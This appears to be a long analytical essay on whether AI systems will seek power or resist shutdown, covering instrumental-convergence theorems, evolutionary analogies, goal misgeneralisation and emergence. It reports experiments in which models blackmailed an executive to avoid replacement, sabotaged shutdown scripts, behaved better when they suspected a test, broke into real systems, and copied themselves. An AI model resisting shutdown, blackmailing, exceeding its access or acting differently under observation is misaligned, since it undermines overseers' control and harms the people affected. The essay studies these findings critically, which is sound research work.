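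R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over all the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent already has, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In the small example, an agent that has been shut down collects the same reward forever, so its power is the average of one random value, 1/2. An agent that is still on can move to the best of three outcomes, so its power is the average of the highest of three random values, 3/4.

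The theorem doesn't require random values. We can assign any four different values to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest value in six of these assignments, and one of the other outcomes does in the remaining 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures available after another, and the agent can reach these futures only through those two actions. Then at least as many assignments favour the first action as favour the second.

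They proved the shutdown result for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Under most reward functions, such an agent avoids any particular final state, and programmers often represent shutdown as a single final state. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

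Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their agents act optimally in a world with a finite number of states, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal. They also acknowledged that they had counted every assignment of values equally, though some may be much more likely in practice. They conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

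Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He blames the widespread idea that agents trained by reinforcement learning try to maximise reward. So the questionable assumption behind his work was about training and had little to do with the word "drive".

### What the count leaves out

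Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts from the same assumption of random desires and reaches a weaker conclusion. In a single decision, any act is as likely to be better than another as it is to be worse. In the small example, shutdown has an even chance of being better than any one of the other three outcomes, but the system usually avoids it because it can wait and pick the best of those three. Gallow shows that this bias towards having more choices later isn't the same as a bias towards survival.

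He imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. All but one of its plans begin by pulling the trigger, so an agent with random desires will probably risk its life. This bias towards options that lead to more choices doesn't clearly favour an agent getting rid of people either. Other agents tend to force it to make decisions, so a future without humans might contain fewer choices.

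Gallow does find some support for one item on Bostrom's list, the tendency of agents to preserve their current desires. Suppose an agent will choose between *a* and *b*, but could first change its desires to guarantee that it chooses *a*. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever of two outcomes it now prefers. If it changes them, it gets a third outcome, *a* with changed desires. If the agent's current desires assign random values to these outcomes, the better of the first two beats the third two times in three, so keeping its desires is usually the better plan.

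Even the claim about keeping goals has critics. A paper by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals (introduced in Rhyss 2025, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*). This doesn't refute Gallow's example, where keeping the desires is often rational but not required.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, is more concerned with the step from what is useful to an agent to what it will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that AI systems will pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowers humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

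Thorstad also shows that the same counting argument can favour shutdown. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the system can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the small example, if switching off leads to a choice of nine dreams and staying on still leads to three outcomes, nine goals in twelve now favour switching off. If the count is a good guide to behaviour, designers could make most systems accept shutdown just by adding dreams. If it isn't, because a sensible system would see that the dreams are all much the same, then counting outcomes was never a good way to predict its response to shutdown.

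The count also leaves out where values come from. Someone who likes helping an old woman across the street and hates the idea of robbing her could in principle have liked robbing her and hated helping her. Thorstad argues that this possibility has no bearing on what the person will do, and that a decent upbringing makes such values unlikely. Training doesn't draw a system's values at random either. This is the most important objection. It means we can't infer from the count that a trained system will resist shutdown, but we can't infer that it won't either, so we have to look at the system's training and behaviour.

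Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can identify the moral objection, but much weaker evidence of what a model would do when its task and its principles conflict.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis that they will, but doubts that it predicts much, because one can't always say which of an agent's options gives it more power. A chess robot might gain from another computer or from better chess books, and which gives it more power depends on its next goal.

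### Biology as reassurance

In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI would be safe because it never had to evolve, and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. In a passage quoted in *The Selfish Machine*, they say that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", so intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. According to a longer paper of the same title, optimists who reason this way could, without contradiction, fear evolved aliens but not machines we build.

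Zador and LeCun are right about the survival instinct by Hesse's causal condition. Natural selection produced the instinct in animals, and nobody has put a language model through anything that obviously resembles millions of years of predators and rivals. This is a good reply to anyone who believes that intelligence by itself brings a wish to dominate.

Zador and LeCun argue that AI would have no survival instinct because it didn't evolve. This doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot didn't evolve either. Bostrom shares their premise. He expects an alien to have motives typical of evolved creatures, such as avoiding injury and protecting offspring, but says that an artificial mind need not care about any of them. He still concludes that it would often have a reason to stay in operation. Removing one cause of a behaviour doesn't remove the others, and people do many things, such as filing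 tax returns, without an evolved instinct for them. Readers made this objection to LeCun as soon as their article appeared.

Heylighen (2026), who studies self-organising systems, argues in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient* that feelings originate in an organism's need to maintain itself. An organism constantly rebuilds itself, and it dies unless it finds energy and repairs damage, so some things are good for it and others bad. A language model doesn't maintain itself, and it does nothing until someone prompts it. On Heylighen's account, when a model says that it would resist being switched off, it is repeating a pattern from its training texts.

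This may be a good argument that language models have no feelings, but the chess robot doesn't need feelings, only a way of choosing actions by their results. The comparison with a hammer also fits a chatbot better than the agents of late 2026, which often work on a single request for many hours, choosing and carrying out one step after another. If such an agent deletes a file because it is imitating characters in stories, the user still loses the file.

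Amanda Gefter similarly argues in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models. She opens with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television and in a newspaper, in which GPT-4 hires a human to solve a visual puzzle and lies about why it needs help. Gefter calls this version "wildly misleading" and cites the transcripts of the test. She is right that people should check such stories against the records, but a badly told story about one test doesn't show what happened in others.

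*A New Form Of Life* (Haseltine, 2026) defines life by reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy, and concludes that AI systems are already alive. Haseltine argues that their dependence on data centres doesn't disqualify them, because viruses depend on cells and people depend on the Earth. Heylighen instead groups AI with tools such as hammers because he considers self-maintenance essential to sentience, a requirement that Haseltine's definition of life leaves out.

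The two writers could both be right, since a thing might count as alive without being sentient, but we can't predict from either conclusion what an AI system will do when someone tries to turn it off. An influenza virus is alive by Haseltine's definition but doesn't plan, while the chess robot plans whether or not anyone calls it alive.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Language models have sometimes interfered with their own shutdown in tests, and people have explained this in at least four ways. The explanations lead to different expectations about when the behaviour should appear and what should stop it.

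| Explanation | When the model should resist | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | Whenever shutdown threatens, even if it has no task left | Very little, since the urge doesn't depend on the task |
| Instrumental subgoal | When shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal | A finished task, a successor that will finish it, or a goal that includes accepting shutdown |
| Imitation of stories | When the situation resembles fiction about threatened machines | Duller wording of the same facts |
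| Misread instructions | When two instructions conflict and it follows the wrong one | A clear statement of which comes first |

A model's self-preserving behavior may have more than one cause. The model could learn from stories how a threatened machine behaves, and then behave that way only when shutdown would interrupt its work.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In the best known of these experiments, Anthropic researchers (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025, *Agentic Misalignment*) gave 16 leading models control of an email account at an invented company. In the main version, the model had the goal of promoting American industry. It then learned from emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that day, and that this executive was having an affair.

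Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had deliberately closed off most harmless ways for the model to protect its goal, so these figures don't estimate how often models would do this in a real workplace. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

In other versions of the experiment, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals. When they kept only the threat, some models still resorted to blackmail. When they kept only the conflict, some models leaked confidential documents to another company. Pursuit of the assigned goal can explain these leaks, but a survival instinct or subgoal cannot, because nothing was threatening those models.

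Misunderstanding explains little of the blackmail. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit their private affairs reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. Because a model can state the right principle and still act against it, GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad is limited evidence.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. A model that was only acting out a story would have had no reason to blackmail less often once it had decided the company was invented. But Claude may have behaved better because it thought someone was grading it, and its stated view of the situation may not have been what guided its behaviour.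 The result makes imitation a less complete explanation but does not rule it out.

### Shutdown tests and clearer instructions

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, tested shutdown more directly. In experiments reported in May 2025, each model worked on a series of simple mathematics problems and was told partway through that its computer was about to shut down. When instructed to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's codex-mini interfered with it in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one. Without that instruction, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered in nine of 100 runs and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three.

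News reports described the models' interference with shutdown as a sign of self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, noticed that the model had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them. They read Gemini's reasoning and found that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task. When they rewrote the instructions to say that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped interfering.

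The resistance vanished once the instructions clarified the order of two tasks, which should not happen if these three models had an urge to stay on. This is strong evidence against a survival instinct, at least in this setting. But the result doesn't show whether the models misread the original instructions or resisted shutdown as an instrumental subgoal. The new wording made the instructions clearer and also changed what counted as success, so a system that resists shutdown only to finish its work would comply too. A better test of these explanations would be to let a model finish every problem and then announce the shutdown. The model would then have a reason to resist only if it had a survival instinct or was acting out a story about a frightened machine.

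Palisade's later paper makes misreading less convincing as a general explanation. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported that several newer models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to, at rates of up to 97%. Clearer and more emphatic instructions generally reduced the interference. Wording that evoked self-preservation also affected the rates, which fits imitation better than a misreading of which instruction took priority.

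Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it came in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it came in the user's message, even though developers usually train models to give the system prompt more authority. None of the four explanations fits this result well, and there are probably others. A habit learned in training, such as focusing on the most recent request, might explain it.

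Together the experiments favour the instrumental explanation over instinct, though wording and imitation also contributed and nobody has measured their effects separately. The experiments support only a modest version of the instrumental explanation, because the models removed an obstacle to an assigned task, which is far narrower than the general pursuit of resources and power that Omohundro predicted. Thorstad's distinction between what is useful to a system and what it will pursue, and how far, also applies here.

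### Real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models did damage outside the laboratory. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a setup error had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

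The models had seen evidence that the systems were real but gave it too little weight, and Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. The assessment covers only these four incidents, and Anthropic has an interest in the verdict because it built the models.

We can write the threat model for these cases without any biological words. A capable system had a task that required breaking into computers, a false description of where it was, and a connection that should not have existed, and it carried on despite evidence that it should stop. It did not need a wish to survive or a general interest in power. Anyone who trusted the system because it had never evolved a survival instinct would have had no reason to check the connection. People who expected a dangerous system to fight for its survival might also have watched for deception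 and missed one that was openly doing its task in the wrong place.

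## Human evolution as evidence about the goals of trained systems

The designers of Omohundro's chess robot gave it the goal of playing chess. Developers instead train a language model to score well, and any goals it has are a product of that training. Several writers on AI risk use human evolution to argue that these goals will probably differ from the ones the developers intended. Critics answer that evolution and training are too different for us to learn anything from the comparison. Researchers have also produced small versions of the problem in trained networks, so they can now check the central claim without the comparison.

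### From an illustration to a main argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants.
2. It produced people who mostly want other things, such as good food, sex and love. For most of the past, people who pursued these things also tended to leave descendants.
3. Circumstances changed, and the two came apart. People who use contraception still want sex but have fewer children.
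4. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the relevant way, since both processes keep changes that improve a score.
5. A system trained on one objective may therefore come to want something else, and the difference may show only when its circumstances change.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step.

The comparison goes back at least to online discussions in 2016. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave it a technical vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for good weights. A bottle cap isn't one, because its designer did the searching for a shape that would keep water in. A trained network might likewise do no searching, or it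 might have learned to search through plans, which would make it a second optimiser with its own objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". Making its objective match the training objective is the inner alignment problem.

In the evolutionary example in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019), natural selection is the first optimiser and the human brain is the second. A person's decision not to have children shows how the brain's objective can differ from natural selection's. But Hubinger et al. put little weight on the biology. In a footnote, they call the example an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They also wanted to replace an earlier term, "optimization daemons", because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic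 connotations.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute added a prediction about when alignment would fail. He expected a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work very well in domains far beyond their training and become able to reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, do. He thought their alignment would predictably fail to carry over to the new domains.

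Yudkowsky and Soares took the comparison to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes the comparison as their primary argument that alignment methods based on gradient descent are doomed. The argument is that evolution optimised people purely for reproduction, yet people don't mind wearing condoms, so there is no reason to expect training a language model to go any better. Hubinger and colleagues had used the same example to support a much weaker claim.

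### A billion updates per generation

The best-known reply is Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), which won first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. Pope argues that evolution changed genes, and the genes built a brain that then learned for itself, so evolution didn't train people's minds the way developers train a network.

He compares the speeds of the two processes. If a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes

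2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

while natural selection changes the genes once. In other animals, Pope says, everything an individual has learned is lost when it dies. People pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, that is worth about 126,000 updates per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do. Nobody really knows how to count a brain's updates, and Pope exaggerates the contrast with animals, since young chimpanzees learn some skills from their elders. But the gap is so large that his argument would survive big errors in either direction.

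On this account, humans pulled ahead suddenly because an enormous amount of learning had been going to waste until culture began to preserve it. Developers waste far less, because they put most of their computing into training one large model rather than training millions of small ones and deleting them. Pope says that to repeat what happened to humans, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective doesn't mention human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and never interfere with it. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other companies can't learn much about their own cars from that.

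Pope also objects to using contraception to show what happens when a system learns its goals in one environment and then enters another. People alive today each learned their wants from scratch in the modern world, not on the savannah. In machine learning terms, ancient and modern people are separate training runs, so the difference between them doesn't show how one trained system behaves when its environment changes.

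Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the sudden jump in human capabilities, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should not cite evolution at all when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. This is a strict form of Hesse's causal condition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. He is right that finding one cause of a sudden jump doesn't exclude others. But anyone who expects a jump from another cause has to name that cause, and the evidence for it will then come from AI.

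Pope names two possible causes: AI systems that contribute to AI research and AI systems that seek out new training data for themselves. One reader of his essay suggested a third, based on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength within days by playing against itself. If someone found a stable way for language models to keep learning like that, they might improve just as abruptly. Another reader replied that any large and sudden improvement in methods would have this effect, and that there was no special reason to expect one here. Both readers based their arguments on machine learning rather than human evolution.

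The same kind of learning is also central to Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate. Byrnes doesn't think human evolution is a great analogy for advanced AI either, and he proposes a different one. He is still "mostly pessimistic", so it is possible to reject the analogy without sharing Pope's optimism.

### Do the differences break the inference?

Pope's point about separate training runs breaks the argument's third step, which used contraception as an example of a trained system meeting new circumstances. Defenders can still make a simpler claim, that selection for reproduction produced minds that don't value reproduction as such. In Zack M. Davis's *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist named Doomimir says that evolution is our only example of an outer process producing an inner general intelligence, and that fitness isn't represented anywhere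 in our motivations.

No early human had the concept of genetic fitness, so it is hard to see how natural selection could have given people a motive to pursue it. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and harm from their training text, and developers can reward behaviour that depends on them. One reason people don't care about their genes therefore doesn't apply to these models, though this doesn't show that a model will care about honesty. Doomimir also remarks that we have only one example, which is another reason to draw modest conclusions from human evolution.

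Another proposed difference turns out to matter less. According to a reader's summary of Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), evolution could influence the brain only indirectly, through the genome, while developers train the whole system directly. Gradient descent does adjust every weight, but it gets its instructions from the training examples. Hubinger and colleagues describe a program that learns to find doors in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. Two possible rewards are

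R₁ = 1 for reaching a door, otherwise 0

R₂ = 1 for reaching something red, otherwise 0

If only the doors in the training mazes are red, R₁ and R₂ are always equal. A network that looks for doors and a network that looks for red things can then get identical scores, so the score gives gradient descent no basis for favoring either one, however precisely it can adjust the weights. Which network training produces must depend on something else, such as which is easier to learn. In a building with blue doors and red fire extinguishers, the first network would look for the doors and the second for the extinguishers.

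A bigger difference is that developers can test a model, notice that it heads for fire extinguishers, and train it again, whereas evolution has no such way to correct a person who learns habits that lead to fewer children. This is the reason to prefer selective breeding as a comparison, since a breeder has a purpose and looks at the results. But breeding is also a biological metaphor, and a reassuring one because it brings to mind friendly dogs. Its literal meaning here is that developers can correct the faults they find. They will miss faults that show only in situations they never tried, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail experiment.

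Another critic, Jacob Cannell, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argues that human intelligence was a huge success by evolution's measure, because there are now so many of us. He adds that if intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, we would expect to find the ruins of their cities. The population argument is a fair correction to the claim that evolution failed completely. The missing ruins are weaker evidence, because we know of only one species that has built cities, and if it had died out nobody would be here to discuss it. People could also keep having plenty of children for reasons unrelated to genetic fitness, then stop if those reasons changed.

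Alex Turner rejects the idea that trained agents try to maximise reward, and this bears on the last step. If he is right, a trained system will normally have goals other than its reward, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but that need not be a failure. Someone who trains a robot to tidy a room wants a tidy room, and would be alarmed if the robot's only goal were a high score.

### The claim without the biology

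The argument still works without evolution. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, training can't distinguish between them, so the system may learn the wrong one and act on it in situations where the two lead to different behaviour. Anyone who accepts the red-door example should accept this argument too.

The plain version, though, leaves out how often systems will learn the wrong goal, how far that goal will be from the right one, and whether the difference will appear suddenly. In the biological version, readers get all of these from the human case, in which the mismatch seems nearly total and the change came late and fast. Pope traces these features to the peculiar way evolution works. For AI they are neutral features in Hesse's sense, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether AI systems share them.

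Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the first such experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, final version 2022). They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else was worth any, so the reward described exactly what they wanted. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" were equally good strategies.

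Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The program still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Training on many levels doesn't prevent this if they all share the same ambiguity. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and still classed the result as goal misgeneralisation, the usual name for this failure.

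The coin did have some influence. The program missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues estimated for a player who couldn't see it. To find out what else the program was pursuing, they let it pass through the wall at the end. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so it wasn't aiming for the wall. Yet the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Two parts of one system had learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it harder to assume that a trained system must have a single goal.

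Three more games produced other versions of the failure:

- **Cheese.** A program that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- **Lines and gems.** A program trained to reach yellow lines had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem, in 89% of 102 runs.
- **Keys and chests.** The program earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes the program went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

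The keys are an ordinary instrumental subgoal, since they matter only because they open chests. The program kept collecting them when they no longer helped, which a perfect planner like the chess robot would never do. Choosing the gem over the line is less clearly a mistake. Nothing in the training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so only someone who already knew that the developers meant lines could call the gem wrong.

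### What "goal" means here, and what fixes it

Langosco and colleagues tried to make "goal", one of McDermott's suspect names, measurable. In a small grid world, they calculated how probable a program's path would be if the program were heading for some square, and how probable the same path would be if the program were following an arbitrary movement rule. They call the program goal-directed if the first explanation fits better. By this test, a program that kept going to where the target used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. A program that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of about 7%.

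This definition covers only behaviour, so a program can meet it without representing a goal or searching for plans. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate Hubinger's mesa-optimisers, and they admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. The word "goal", when applied to a language model, therefore still mostly describes what the model tends to do.

The CoinRun failure was surprisingly easy to reduce. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the program pursued the coin far more reliably. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of each level, and their program then handled coins anywhere in the level. The failure in the cheese maze was harder to reduce, since the program kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large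 area. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program pursued the coin correctly when it continued to learn in the changed levels without any information about rewards there.

These remedies depend on knowing which two things went together in training. That is easy when researchers paired them deliberately, but may be very hard when a model has learned from a large part of the internet. The experiments also used small networks and situations built to be ambiguous, so we can't infer from them how often the same confusion occurs in commercial systems.

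Goal misgeneralisation is different from reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high score in a way the developers didn't want. The CoinRun program scored badly in the new levels, even though the scoring was sound. From the outside, these and other failures can look alike. The Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 also carried out a task competently in the wrong place, but their instructions were misleading, so those cases are not clear evidence that training had given them a wrong goal.

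The evolutionary comparison deserves some credit for this research. Langosco and colleagues use people's love of rich food to illustrate their hypothesis, and they took the idea for the cheese maze from Hubinger. Boyd thought metaphors should help a young science in this way. Once the experiments existed, however, they were more useful than the comparison, which suggests that training may go wrong but would not have led anyone to move 2% of the coins.

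### Natural selection among AI systems

A separate argument is that AI systems will themselves evolve, whereas the previous one used evolution only as a precedent. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), who works at the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI systems that deceive people, seek power and look after themselves. He calls such systems selfish, but he means only that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, as a liver fluke does without intending anything.

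He relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out, and argues that AI development meets them all:

1. **Variation.** The individuals must differ. Companies build different AI systems, and customers adapt them to different jobs.
2. **Inheritance.** Later individuals must resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse code, data and designs, and imitate their rivals. Hendrycks calls this retention, because it requires only similarity and no literal reproduction.
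3. **Differential reproduction.** Some variants must spread more than others. People copy and imitate successful systems and abandon the rest.

All three conditions hold today, at least in this loose sense. But they say nothing about which traits will spread. Hendrycks cites the Price equation to show that selection doesn't depend on biology, and the same equation makes the gap visible. If every copy inherits its trait exactly, the equation reduces to

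change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies each individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all AI assistants ask permission before taking a risky step (z = 1) and half don't (z = 0). If customers order three new copies of every cautious assistant and one of every reckless one, w̄ is 2, the covariance is 0.5, and the share of cautious assistants rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%. If customers prefer the reckless ones by the same margin, the share falls to 25%. Selection takes place in both cases.

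Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Users gave up slow and insecure browsers, rivals copied Chrome, and browsers got better at serving their users. The example shows that competition can select for usefulness, although he would answer that browsers don't act on their own, and that selection becomes worrying when it works on agents that do.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop this objection in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that a process can meet them while being much less Darwinian than the evolution of wild animals. AI developers borrow ideas across lineages, replace whole designs at once, and can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, where breeders may select for docility. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would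 be very dangerous if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

Hendrycks has a better argument that hardly relies on evolutionary theory. Customers can judge a system only by what they see, so one that merely appears useful may sell as well as one that is. A company whose AI is told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than a company whose AI obeys it, and may do better until someone finds out. We can describe this threat model in terms of buyers, competitors and hidden faults. It also suggests remedies, such as better testing and heavier penalties, that we might overlook if we thought of AI systems as a rival species.

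Biologists joined the debate in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomes the distinction, which resembles his own, but thinks ecosystem scenarios are further away than Müller et al. suggest.

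In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge complex systems by their behaviour and can't test for every rare disaster. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve, but say it makes a shift to uncontrolled evolution possible.

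Evolution by natural selection requires more than self-copying. The copies must also differ in ways that they pass on, and those differences must affect how well they spread. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses reproduce without any source of variation, which makes them a marginal case of natural selection at best. Viruses still do plenty of damage. An AI system that breaks into computers and copies itself would be a serious security problem from the first copy, so waiting for signs of evolution would mean responding too late.

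In *Darwin in the machine*, Nugen (2025) considers how such language affects its audience. She examines evolutionary narratives in evolutionary computing, artificial life and writing on existential risk, and criticises those that present AI systems as separate, autonomous organisms or as a new species under the same pressures as living species. She recommends that researchers think harder about the limits of these comparisons and work with other disciplines to correct misinformation about both AI and evolution.

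Her point about individuals exposes a difficulty in Hendrycks's argument. Natural selection requires something that varies and leaves copies, and in AI that could be a set of weights, one running copy of a program, a company's product line or a training method. The prediction depends on which of these is being selected. If it is a product line, a system that resists its own replacement is a nuisance to a company that wants to sell the next version, and selection may work against it. But the same resistance helps a running copy spread if it can install itself elsewhere. The word "species" makes this choice easy to miss, because we already know what the individuals in a species are.

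*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) asks for measurements in place of the general distinction between breeders and ecosystems. Rana and Singh want regulators to assess both a model and the whole system around it, and to have a repeatable way of deciding when that system has become evolvable enough to need controls. An inspector could start by checking whether the system can launch new copies without approval, whether changes in one copy carry over to the next, and who can shut them all down.

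## Emergence and the expectation of sudden new abilities

Forecasts such as Soares's "sharp left turn" assume that AI abilities can jump. In 2022 researchers reported that language models were already making smaller jumps, and called the results emergent abilities. The word "emergent" comes from debates about chemistry and life, where it was associated with novelties that nobody could have foreseen. A reply in 2023 traced many of the jumps to the way researchers scored the models. Scoring does not explain some of the abrupt changes, but researchers have since forecast at least one of these in advance.

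### From chemistry to language models

George Henry Lewes, an English philosopher, introduced the term "emergence" in 1875. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, he contrasted emergent effects with resultant ones, which we can calculate by adding up their causes. A machine's weight is resultant because it is the sum of the weights of its parts. John Stuart Mill had drawn a similar distinction in 1843, using chemistry. An acid and a base react to make salt and water, a result that is not the sum of what each does alone.

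The larger dispute was about whether physics and chemistry could explain life completely. Mechanists held that they could, while vitalists thought that living things contained an extra directing principle. The British emergentists rejected this principle but believed that matter gains irreducibly new properties when organised in certain ways.

C. D. Broad gave the most developed version in 1925. He argued that even a "mathematical archangel" who knew everything about the atoms and had unlimited skill in calculation could not predict the smell of ammonia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains that Broad saw unpredictability as a consequence of emergence, not its definition. He thought new properties were unpredictable because they obeyed fundamental laws of their own. Once someone had observed such a law, it was as useful for making predictions as any other.

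In *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, Hilbert and Sartenaer attribute the movement's decline to philosophical criticism, including the complaint that emergentists gave no reason to believe in emergent properties and asked people to accept them with "natural piety". Historians of philosophy usually say that quantum mechanics ended the movement by explaining chemical bonds, but Hilbert and Sartenaer found no evidence that anyone at the time saw quantum mechanics as a serious threat to it.

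The physicist Philip Anderson revived a milder version of the idea in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that the same fundamental laws govern everything, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before they did so. Anderson wrote that a crystal "suddenly and unpredictably" displays a new symmetry, and that very large systems go through mathematically sharp phase transitions. He also warned that there might be no useful parallel between these simple physical cases and complex biological or cultural ones.

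Fifty years later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, took a general definition of emergence from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who had based it on Anderson's essay. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and compared its appearance to a phase transition. They inferred from their definition that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

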